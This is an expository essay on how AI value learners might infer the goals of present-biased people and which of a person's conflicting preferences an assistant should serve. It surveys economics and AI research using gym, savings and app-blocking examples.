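The difference can be tiny. With a θ of 2 in the example above, the naive person spends 49.7 in the first period and the sophisticated person 49.3. Groneck and colleagues find larger differences over a whole life. Their result also holds when investment returns are uncertain, but not when wages are uncertain or people cannot borrow freely, and most households face at least one of these conditions. A person's savings could therefore give a learner some evidence of their type, but to interpret it the learner would need to know θ, which it would have to infer from the same savings.

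### Menus that separate the types

Behaviour can sometimes rule out naivety or sophistication if the learner sees the same person choose from several menus. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, look for patterns of choice that a naive or a sophisticated person could never produce. The observer sees only the person's choices, not their plans. The tests assume stable preferences in each period but no formula for utility or discounting.

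For example, suppose two restaurants both normally serve soup, pasta and cake. One day the restaurant on the left has run out of cake, and another day the one on the right has. On both days, the person goes to the restaurant without cake and has soup.

A naive person would not do this, because their favourite plan on the first day was a meal without cake at the left restaurant, and that meal was still available on the second day. A sophisticated person might well do it, because they expect to give in to cake wherever it is on the menu.

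Now suppose both restaurants serve burgers and pizza, but each day only one has salad. The person goes to whichever one has salad, but eats a burger at the right restaurant and pizza at the left. A naive person might do this because they plan to eat the salad each time. A sophisticated person knows they will eat a burger at the right restaurant and pizza at the left whether or not there is salad, so they should go to the same restaurant every time.

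Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that a general version of each test is exact if the person never makes the same first choice twice. Choices that pass the naive test could then have come from a naive person, and likewise for the sophisticated test. But many sets of choices pass both tests. The tests also don't allow for mistakes, and someone who just likes a change of restaurant could produce either pattern.

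An earlier test by Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021) needed only one series of purchases per household, so economists could apply it to ordinary survey data. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that some data pass this test even though no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumer would generate them. They consider their own tests better suited to laboratory experiments, where the researcher controls the menus.

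### Estimating present bias from everyday choices

Economists have also tried to estimate β and δ from everyday decisions. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a manuscript posted in 2025, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study a sophisticated person whose choices also depend on random shocks to utility. They fix the utility of one option at zero and prove that, for any pattern of choices and any values of β and δ, exactly one set of utilities explains the pattern. Choices alone therefore cannot rule out any value of β. Heidhues and Strack found the same for completion times.

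To get further, researchers assume that some circumstances change what a person can expect later without changing what they enjoy now. The size of such a circumstance's effect on today's choice indicates how much weight the person gives to the future. With two such assumptions, usually only a limited number of (β, δ) pairs fit the data.

In simulations, however, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately. The product is the weight a person gives the next period relative to the present. Someone with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.99 gives it a weight of 0.594, and so does someone with a β of 0.66 and a δ of 0.9. The first person is strongly biased towards the present but otherwise very patient, while the second is impatient about every delay. They differ only in how they weigh outcomes at least two periods away.

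*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives conditions under which a single answer fits the data, but it too covers only sophisticated people. Both papers also assume a particular distribution for the random shocks, and in Heidhues and Strack's example a similar assumption was enough to make choices look present-biased.

Partial naivete is harder to identify because it adds β̂ to the unknowns. In 2015, Fang and Wang claimed they could identify β, β̂ and δ together, and applied their method to decisions about mammograms. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (2019), Abbring and Daljord point out that the choices give three fewer equations than the model has unknowns. They also find that Fang and Wang's main claim has no bearing on whether the model can be identified, and that its proof is wrong. Abbring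 and colleagues nonetheless think such a model may be identifiable with the right extra assumptions.

### Noisy foresight as a rival explanation

People without present bias may also seem to reverse their preferences. Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) models a perfectly patient person who cannot picture the future clearly. This person's estimate of a delayed reward's value has a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. They combine the estimate with the usual value of such rewards, and rely more on the usual value when the estimate is less reliable.

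If the usual value is zero, the person on average treats a reward of u at delay t as worth u/(1 + kt). This is hyperbolic discounting, except that k measures how quickly the error grows relative to how much such rewards vary. The person will therefore tend to switch to a smaller, earlier reward when it becomes immediate, as a hyperbolic discounter does.

Strictly speaking, this is not a preference reversal, because people's information improves as the rewards get closer. But an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the difference. These people also look naive, because they expect to judge better later and so don't want to commit themselves. A learner that mistook them for naive hyperbolic discounters might try to restrict their choices, when they need a clearer picture of the later reward.

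Gabaix and Laibson suggest ways to tell the two explanations apart. If foresight is the problem, people should be more patient in areas where they have experience and when they have time to think, and less patient when they are distracted. They cite a study in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a similar task that resembled foraging. In their model, a reward that is worse than usual can also look better from further away, which never happens with something pleasant under ordinary discounting.

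Noisy foresight can't be the whole explanation, because some of Schilbach's rickshaw drivers paid for commitment, and noisy foresight gives no reason to do that. Augenblick and Rabin's participants did the same kind of task for weeks, so they should have known how unpleasant it was, yet they still chose less of it for the present. For unfamiliar choices, though, a learner should include noisy foresight among its possible explanations.

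### Keeping several types in play

Without new data, the learner can still treat the person's type as unknown, as Evans and colleagues did. It can also add the resolute type and allow a separate β̂ for each person and domain.

How much such a learner can infer depends on which behaviour it observes. Suppose people in the gym example make no errors, the costs and k are again known, the three types are equally likely, and b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Someone who joins and skips must be naive, but few naive people do this. If someone leaves without joining, the probability that they are sophisticated rises only from 33 to 37 per cent. If someone joins and exercises, the probability that they are resolute rises only to 35 per cent. Seeing the same person do the same thing every January adds no information.

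The mixture is still useful for decisions. After someone leaves, this learner assigns a probability of about 6 per cent that they would have wanted an arrangement that made them exercise. A learner that assumed naivete would assign this zero probability and never offer such an arrangement.

Estimating β̂ for each domain adds many unknowns, and most people will provide only a few observations in each. The learner would have to start from averages for similar people and choices, so its conclusions about one person would mostly reflect what others do.

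Kim and colleagues fitted a mixture of planning depths, rather than types, to people's behaviour in road-crossing and driving tasks. Their algorithm first learns one reward function while giving every depth equal weight, then estimates which depths fit each situation. It imitated people less well when it estimated both together. The estimated depths correlated with how anxious and impulsive people said they were, so they may reflect real differences between people. But because the algorithm estimated the rewards first, what it learned about a person's planning could not change its estimate of what they wanted.

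### Asking for forecasts and offering commitments

The learner can also collect data other than ordinary behaviour. The four gym-goers from the start of this section show what each kind of data adds:

| Person | Rewards for joining, exercising and the benefits | Usual behaviour | Expects that as a member they would | Would pay for an arrangement that made them exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, wants to be fit | −1, −16, 30 | joins, then skips | exercise | no |
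| Naive, enjoys only joining | 1, −1, 0 | joins, then skips | go home | no |
| Sophisticated, wants to be fit | −1, −16, 30 | leaves | go home | yes, up to 1 |
| Sophisticated, no interest | −1, −1, 0 | leaves | go home | no |

A person's forecast of their own behaviour can tell the two naive people apart, because only the first expects to exercise. It can't tell the two sophisticated people apart, because both know they would go home. Offering commitment distinguishes only the sophisticated pair, so a learner that doesn't know whether a person is naive or sophisticated needs both kinds of data.

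The same data distinguish the two savers with logarithmic utility. The naive saver expects to spend 30 in the second period, while the sophisticated saver expects to spend 40. The sophisticated saver would also give up about 3.5 of their 120 for an arrangement that enforced the even split.

The most someone would pay for an arrangement can reveal more than whether they would accept it. If the learner knows the costs, the gym arrangement is worth b/3 − 9 to a sophisticated person who would otherwise stay at home, so the learner can calculate b from the most that person would pay.

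Real answers are less reliable than those in the table. Forecasts can be wishful, or right for the wrong reasons. People often accept commitments by mistake, so the learner should also offer the opposite contract. Noisy foresight is another possible reason for refusing a commitment.

Abbring and colleagues recommend using data on demand for commitment to help estimate β and δ, because such data are closer to what defines present bias than the data economists usually have. As far as they knew, nobody had yet formally included demand for commitment in models of this kind.

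### Changing what people experience

Stronger interventions than an offer of commitment can reveal more. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and who may misperceive the results. Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will seem to succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the user will act exactly like one who sees results accurately and whose option does succeed 60 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer that sees only the choices cannot do better than guess which kind of user it is watching.

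In confirmation bias, people ignore more of their failures as they become more confident in an option. An observer can test for this by making the option fail many times in a row. A user who perceives the failures accurately gives up on the option, while a biased user who is confident enough keeps choosing it. The test may not work when the misperception does not depend on what the user believes.

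The result is about confirmation bias, so it does not show which interventions would reveal time inconsistency. Changes that Heidhues and colleagues propose, such as a permanent price rise, are natural candidates. Interventions also burden the person, and few people would accept an assistant that sabotaged their choices to find out how they think.

### Learning the bias from data

Instead of choosing among known types, a learner could try to learn from examples how people plan. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this alone does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's rewards in some tasks.

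To test the second approach, they trained a neural network on 7,000 simulated examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They scored each inferred reward function by how much of the available true reward an optimal planner would collect by following it.

For naive people who also made random errors, the score was about 98 per cent. It was 77 per cent when the network assumed only random errors, and 53 per cent when it assumed perfect planning. The results for sophisticated people were almost the same. But when the learner knew no rewards and did not start by assuming near-optimal planning, the average score was below 3 per cent.

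The method relied heavily on known rewards, which are hard to obtain for real people. A designer might be confident that a chess player wants to win, but how someone plans at chess is little help in predicting whether they will go to the gym. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The method could work where researchers know people's goals from another source and the new task is very similar. But when someone breaks a resolution, it is usually unclear whether they really wanted the goal.

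### People who know they are being learned from

Unlike the people in the cases so far, users of recommendation systems often try to influence what the system learns about them. Someone may skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want the system to show them more like it.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who steer an algorithm that maximises the time they spend. A deliberate part of the user decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. Some users stay longer on a tempting item than on another that is worth more to them. If they always open what the algorithm offers, it will keep offering the tempting item. They can refuse it, but then they lose the value they would have got from it.

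Shirali shows that when most other users' behaviour favours the tempting item, a user will refuse it only if they look more than r_b/(r_b − r_a) interactions ahead, where r_b is the value of the better item and r_a the value of the tempting one. The threshold is 5 interactions if the items are worth 10 and 8, and 10 interactions if they are worth 10 and 9, so steering is hardest when the items are close in value.

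Two users with the same rewards can therefore lead the algorithm to opposite conclusions. A learner that does not account for users steering it would infer that a user who looks far enough ahead to refuse an item worth 8 dislikes it, and that a user who opens it every time wants it most. Foresight here means looking further ahead, not predicting one's own preference reversals, so this model does not show whether naive or sophisticated people would steer more.

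Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves, which is more than most users or systems know. But he cites empirical evidence from two other research groups that people do adapt their behaviour to influence recommendations. If so, a learner that observes someone before and after they find out about the learner may record two different patterns of choice, even though the person's goals are the same.

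Users can steer the learner more easily if they have a separate signal, such as a button that shows they don't want an item and takes a little effort to click. In the example with items worth 10 and 8, suppose the tempting item holds attention twice as long and the effort of a click reduces the user's payoff by 1. The threshold then falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Users no longer have to give up the item completely to steer the learner, so it gets a clearer signal of what they want it to learn and less distorted evidence of what they enjoy.

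## Which preferences should count as the person's goals

A learner that predicted someone perfectly would still have to decide which of their preferences to serve. The naive model can correctly predict that a gym member will plan to exercise and then go home, but it doesn't determine whether the plan or going home reflects what the person wants. Two designers who agree on every prediction could therefore build one assistant that urges the member to exercise and another that helps them go home.

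Economists face the same question when they judge whether a policy makes inconsistent people better off, and they have no agreed answer.

### A request to be let back in

Suppose someone asked their assistant last week to keep them off a social media app, and now asks to be let in. Opening the app usually leads to an hour of use, which brings enjoyment worth 20 at once and a later cost of 26 in lost sleep and unfinished work. Stopping after ten minutes would bring 5 at once and a later cost of 2. With a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, the options have these values:

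| | Value last week | Value now | Value without present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten minutes | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| An hour | −3.6 | 4.4 | −6 |

Last week the person liked ten minutes on the app best and the hour least, but now they like the hour best. Stopping after ten minutes is hard because the other fifty give an immediate benefit of 15, while the later harm of 24 counts as only 0.6 × 24 = 14.4. Suppose also that last week the assistant could only block the app completely or leave it open.

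### Treating present bias as an error

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue for judging the options by "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1. By this standard the hour is worth −6, so the assistant should refuse it. Ten minutes would be better than a complete block if the assistant could enforce the limit.

The best argument for this view is that the person ranked the hour last at every earlier date and ranks it first only when the app is within reach. O'Donoghue and Rabin also object to the idea that whatever people choose must be best for them. According to the outline *O'Donoghue and Rabin 2003 on paternalism* (2015), they wrote that economists "will and should be ignored" if they insist that heroin addiction must be optimal for people who choose it.

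But nothing in the person's behaviour shows that β is the error. The same formula would fit someone who judges present pleasures correctly and is too severe when planning ahead. Counting perspectives doesn't settle this either, because most choices people face are about what to do now. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) introduced the term "present-focused preferences", which avoids calling the pattern a bias.

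Setting β to 1 is at least simple, but a hyperbolic discounter has no single long-run perspective. In the gym example, someone with a benefit of 20 doesn't want to join when they reach the front desk, because the full plan is worth 20/3 − 9, or about −2.3. Five steps earlier, the plan is worth slightly more than zero to them, and far enough in advance, any benefit above 17 makes joining worthwhile. A learner that takes the long-run view therefore has to choose how far in advance to evaluate the plan. If it chooses a point too early, it may push people to join a gym that they never want to join on the day.

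### Accepting only what every self accepts

A more cautious view treats the person at each date as a separate self. It counts a change as an improvement only if it leaves no self worse off and at least one better off, which economists call the Pareto criterion. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that this criterion and long-run utility often lead to the same conclusions. The two criteria agree, for example, about endless procrastination on a worthwhile task.

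Last week's self prefers blocking the app to using it for an hour, and today's self prefers the hour, so the criterion can't rank the two options. Both selves prefer ten minutes of use to a complete block. But tomorrow's self will suffer the consequences of those ten minutes after the enjoyment is over, so it would prefer the block unless it is glad to have had the fun. Choices can't reveal whether it is glad, because people can't choose their past.

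*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a proposal by the economists Bernheim and Rangel that avoids dividing the person into selves. It separates the options from the conditions of choice, such as when the person chooses or how the options are displayed. One option counts as better than another only if the person's choice between them stays the same when the conditions change. When the choice does change, Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

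This rule can be even more cautious than the Pareto criterion. In the earlier coupon example, every self with a film still to see prefers the fourth film to the first, so the Pareto criterion favours the fourth. But the sophisticated agent chooses the first film when the fourth is available, so on a strict reading of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither film is better.

To reach a verdict in more cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting aside choices that people make when they can't take in the relevant information or carry out what they want to do. If the person wrongly thinks the app will close by itself after ten minutes, the assistant can disregard today's request without judging how patient people should be. But the assistant would be adopting the long-run view again if it disregarded the request just because the person feels tempted, when they know exactly what they will give up by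 spending the hour on the app.

These cautious rules leave some cases undecided, including the app request. An economist can accept that, but the assistant has to either open the app or keep it closed, so a designer who adopts one of these rules still needs a default for such cases.

### Giving authority to the considered plan

A third view gives authority to the plan the person made when they had time to think. Bratman's argument about the second glass of wine supports this view, since the person would regret abandoning the plan. Dold and Schubert (2018) also suggest that economists should think of a person as one self instead of two, defined by its ability to learn and to reflect on new preferences.

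On this view, it matters how the person came to ask for the block. If they looked at a month of screen time and decided to stay off the app completely, the assistant should keep it closed, even though the table favours ten minutes. If they tapped "yes" on a pop-up, last week's request has little more authority than today's. The considered plan can also allow more app use than the long-run view does. Someone might decide, after careful thought, to spend an hour on the app every Friday and accept the lost sleep.

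Advance plans are not always wiser than choices made in the moment. People may understand a need better when they feel it than when they imagine it, and Bénabou and Tirole showed that personal rules can be too strict. Plans also depend on passing moods. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks for the same delivery time. No snack was available immediately, so present bias can't explain the difference. The person with the app might also have made a different request last week if they had asked at a different hour.

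It would not help to ask people in advance which of their preferences should take priority, because their answer would come from their earlier perspective, whose authority is in question.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Under the long-run view, a person's goals are the preferences they would have if they reasoned without error. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification". They argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts how the agent's preferences are expressed in behaviour. Economists use psychology to explain the shell, but simply assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

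"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the assumption that people have hidden consistent preferences. It describes Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. If Joe has a hidden consistent preference between the two foods, SuperReasoner should act on it however the cafeteria displays them.

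SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that they must. If the facts don't determine this, he can follow his inclination without making a reasoning error, and his inclination still depends on how the food is displayed. So removing Joe's errors need not reveal a consistent preference.

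The person with the app could be in the same position. They may know what they gain and lose from the hour, but have no settled view of how much sleep an evening with friends online is worth. If so, a learner that fitted β and then set it to 1 would produce a definite answer, but not one the person already held.

Infante and colleagues accept that some apparent errors are real. For example, a customer who wants the cheapest electricity but misreads a complicated tariff has made a mistake, because prices give an objective ranking of the options. They also allow that a two-system model is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to give up an app looks more like these drug users than like Joe, and their attempts are evidence of a lasting goal.

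Daniel Hausman, a philosopher whose work Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise, questioned both their psychology and their view of what policy is for. Their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can ask for preferences that fit together without claiming that an inner agent already has them. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't help the assistant much, because the person could make their preferences fit together by giving up either last week's ranking or today's.

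*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result with four axioms, including consumer sovereignty and the requirement that what is good for a person should not depend on irrelevant context. It finds that approaches differ mainly in which of these two they use to infer what matters to the person. An assistant that does whatever the person asks at each moment serves a ranking that changes over time. To serve a single ranking, it must sometimes refuse requests.

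Infante and colleagues offer two approaches. An economist can "regularise" inconsistent preferences, which means making them consistent enough for a model to use, without claiming to correct anyone's errors. A value learner could do this too, but it should then be less confident about overriding people. The second approach is to use Sugden's opportunity criterion, under which people's choices are respected whatever preferences lie behind them. This seems to favour opening the app, although someone who wants to be able to lock the app also loses an opportunity if the assistant always opens it when asked.

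### What last week's request meant

The person's type doesn't settle which of their preferences should count, but it does change how the assistant should interpret both requests.

A sophisticated person asked for the block because they foresaw that ten minutes would turn into an hour this evening, and they preferred the block, worth 0, to the hour, worth −3.6. The assistant therefore learns nothing new from today's request, which the person had already predicted. The assistant is in the position of Ulysses' crew, whom he had told in advance to ignore his pleas to be untied.

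A naive person had no such reason. Last week they expected to open the app for ten minutes and stop, so they would have expected a complete block to leave them 1.8 worse off. With these numbers, the same is true of anyone with a β̂ above 0.625. If such a person asked for the block anyway, they may have followed a suggestion or thought they would never miss the app. They didn't mean that request to overrule the one they are making now. Yet the long-run view gives the most reason to protect these people, since they won't protect themselves.

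A resolute person might have asked for the block to record a decision to stay off the app. Temptation alone would not make them ask to be let in, so they have probably learned something new. For example, a friend may have sent them an urgent message through the app. Assuming that the person is resolute therefore shows the most respect for their plan, but it also gives the assistant the best reason to open the app. However, the request is also evidence that the person isn't resolute.

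The assistant will rarely be sure which reading is right. Suppose that, by the long-run standard, wrongly opening the app does 6 units of harm and keeping the person from an urgent message does 60. Opening the app is then better if the chance of an urgent message is above 1 in 11. Asking why the person wants the app may be better still, though someone who is tempted has a reason to invent an emergency.

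### What designers of AI systems have proposed

Training methods already favour some of a person's preferences over others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reports an analysis by Carroll and colleagues of which preferences each method favours. IRL favours the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations. Training on human ratings favours the judgements people make after an interaction, and recommenders that maximise engagement favour what people want in the moment.

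Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform that wants to benefit its users but sees only their engagement. In their model, users with inconsistent preferences can have long sessions and get very little from them. A series of changes can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content changes, since some changes increase both use and enjoyment while others increase only use.

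A platform that followed this model would not treat an hour spent on the app as proof that the hour was worthwhile, so it would need other evidence of what users value. The model assumes that choices in the moment can differ from what people "actually want", so it already presupposes which preferences count. A further complication is that users who steer an algorithm may refuse things they enjoy.

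Other researchers would put the legal duties of a fiduciary on the company that runs the system. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, must act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* how to design AI systems that meet these duties. The designer identifies the context and the people the system serves, assesses their best interests, and then builds a system loyal to those interests.

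One reason not to rely on consent alone is that most users don't read the contracts they sign, and a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent. If the assistant's maker earns money from time spent on the app, it has a reason to treat today's request as what the user really wants. A duty of loyalty would forbid the maker from deciding on the basis of that income.

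The duty doesn't determine which decision is right, because both requests come from the person it protects. Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality for trustees whose beneficiaries want different things. The trustee need not treat the beneficiaries equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism affect how it balances their interests. One could extend this duty to a person's past and present selves, though the law was not written for that case. An impartial trustee would still have to choose which self's request to follow.

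Kanwal and Tran object to all approaches that treat preferences as fixed. They argue that people have several layers of preference, from short-term wants to identity and values, and that these change through interaction, including with AI systems. They therefore propose limits on how a system may change people while it tries to benefit them. One limit, "inner coherence", requires the system to keep the total Σ γᵗDₜ below some tolerance, where Dₜ is the designer's measure of the disagreement between the person's layers at time t. Another, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person would not reject the whole course of events when looking back at the end.

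The app case shows why neither limit is enough alone. The assistant could reduce the disagreement by helping the person keep to their plan, or by weakening their commitment to it until only the urge is left. Someone who has become attached to the app may also look back and approve of the change. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, but they sketch the problem without offering a finished method, so a designer would still have to decide how much change is acceptable.

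A purely cautious rule would achieve little. Carroll and colleagues considered letting a system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it. In the app case, inaction could mean either leaving the block in place or no longer enforcing it, so whoever defines inaction decides the outcome.

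In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) describe Tempo, a system that infers what a person is trying to do from screenshots of their computer and lets them correct its inferences. Tempo builds a hierarchy from single operations up to "strivings", goals the person keeps returning to. It might infer that someone is trying to move to a cheaper city, and the person could change this to trying to build a stable home for a growing family. Tempo then uses the correction as a constraint on later inferences.

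Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated the accuracy of the strivings it attributed to them at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. This is encouraging for the considered-plan view, because people recognised long-term goals that the system had partly inferred from what they did. But the study was short, and it didn't test what should happen when a striving conflicts with a request. Tempo might also find that the app serves a striving that last week's request didn't mention, such as staying close to family abroad.

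### The worry about paternalism

Many people will object that an assistant which refuses today's request is paternalistic, because it puts its own judgement of what is good for an adult above what that adult is asking for. Infante and colleagues compare this kind of policy to a parent limiting a small child's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the child's wish for chocolate is a real desire, not a mistake.

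There is a good reply to the objection when the person asked for the block. The assistant is following one of their own instructions, not its own judgment that the app is bad for them. If it always gave way, nobody could use it to bind themselves, which would also be a loss of freedom, and one that would fall on the people who understand themselves best. But this reply depends on the sophisticated reading. It is weaker if the person agreed to the block without much thought, and it doesn't apply if the assistant inferred a long-run goal from their behaviour and blocked the app unasked.

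In that last case, some would argue that paternalism is unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler's *Nudge* points out that a cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and that its position affects what people choose. Similarly, an assistant has to either show the app somewhere or hide it. But a designer who can't avoid influencing people can still choose how to do it. Infante and colleagues cite Hausman and Welch, who contrast nudges with rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their own decisions. By that distinction, reminding the person why they wanted the block is rational persuasion, while quietly moving the icon is a nudge.

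Governments face a similar choice over goods that people regret consuming. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, find that simple taxes can generally help if the government returns the money to consumers. They also find that "sin licenses", which lead people to choose their future consumption in advance, can sometimes work better. These licenses still favour the earlier preference, but each person sets their own limit, so someone who is happy with their habits can keep them.

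An assistant could offer something similar by opening the app only after a day's wait. Someone who wants the hour tonight currently values an hour tomorrow at −3.6, so they would have no reason to start the wait. Someone whose plans have changed would start it. The wait isn't neutral, because it refuses tonight's request, and it would be useless in an emergency. So the assistant should ask about exceptions when the person first requests the block, and offer the ten-minute limit that it failed to offer last week.
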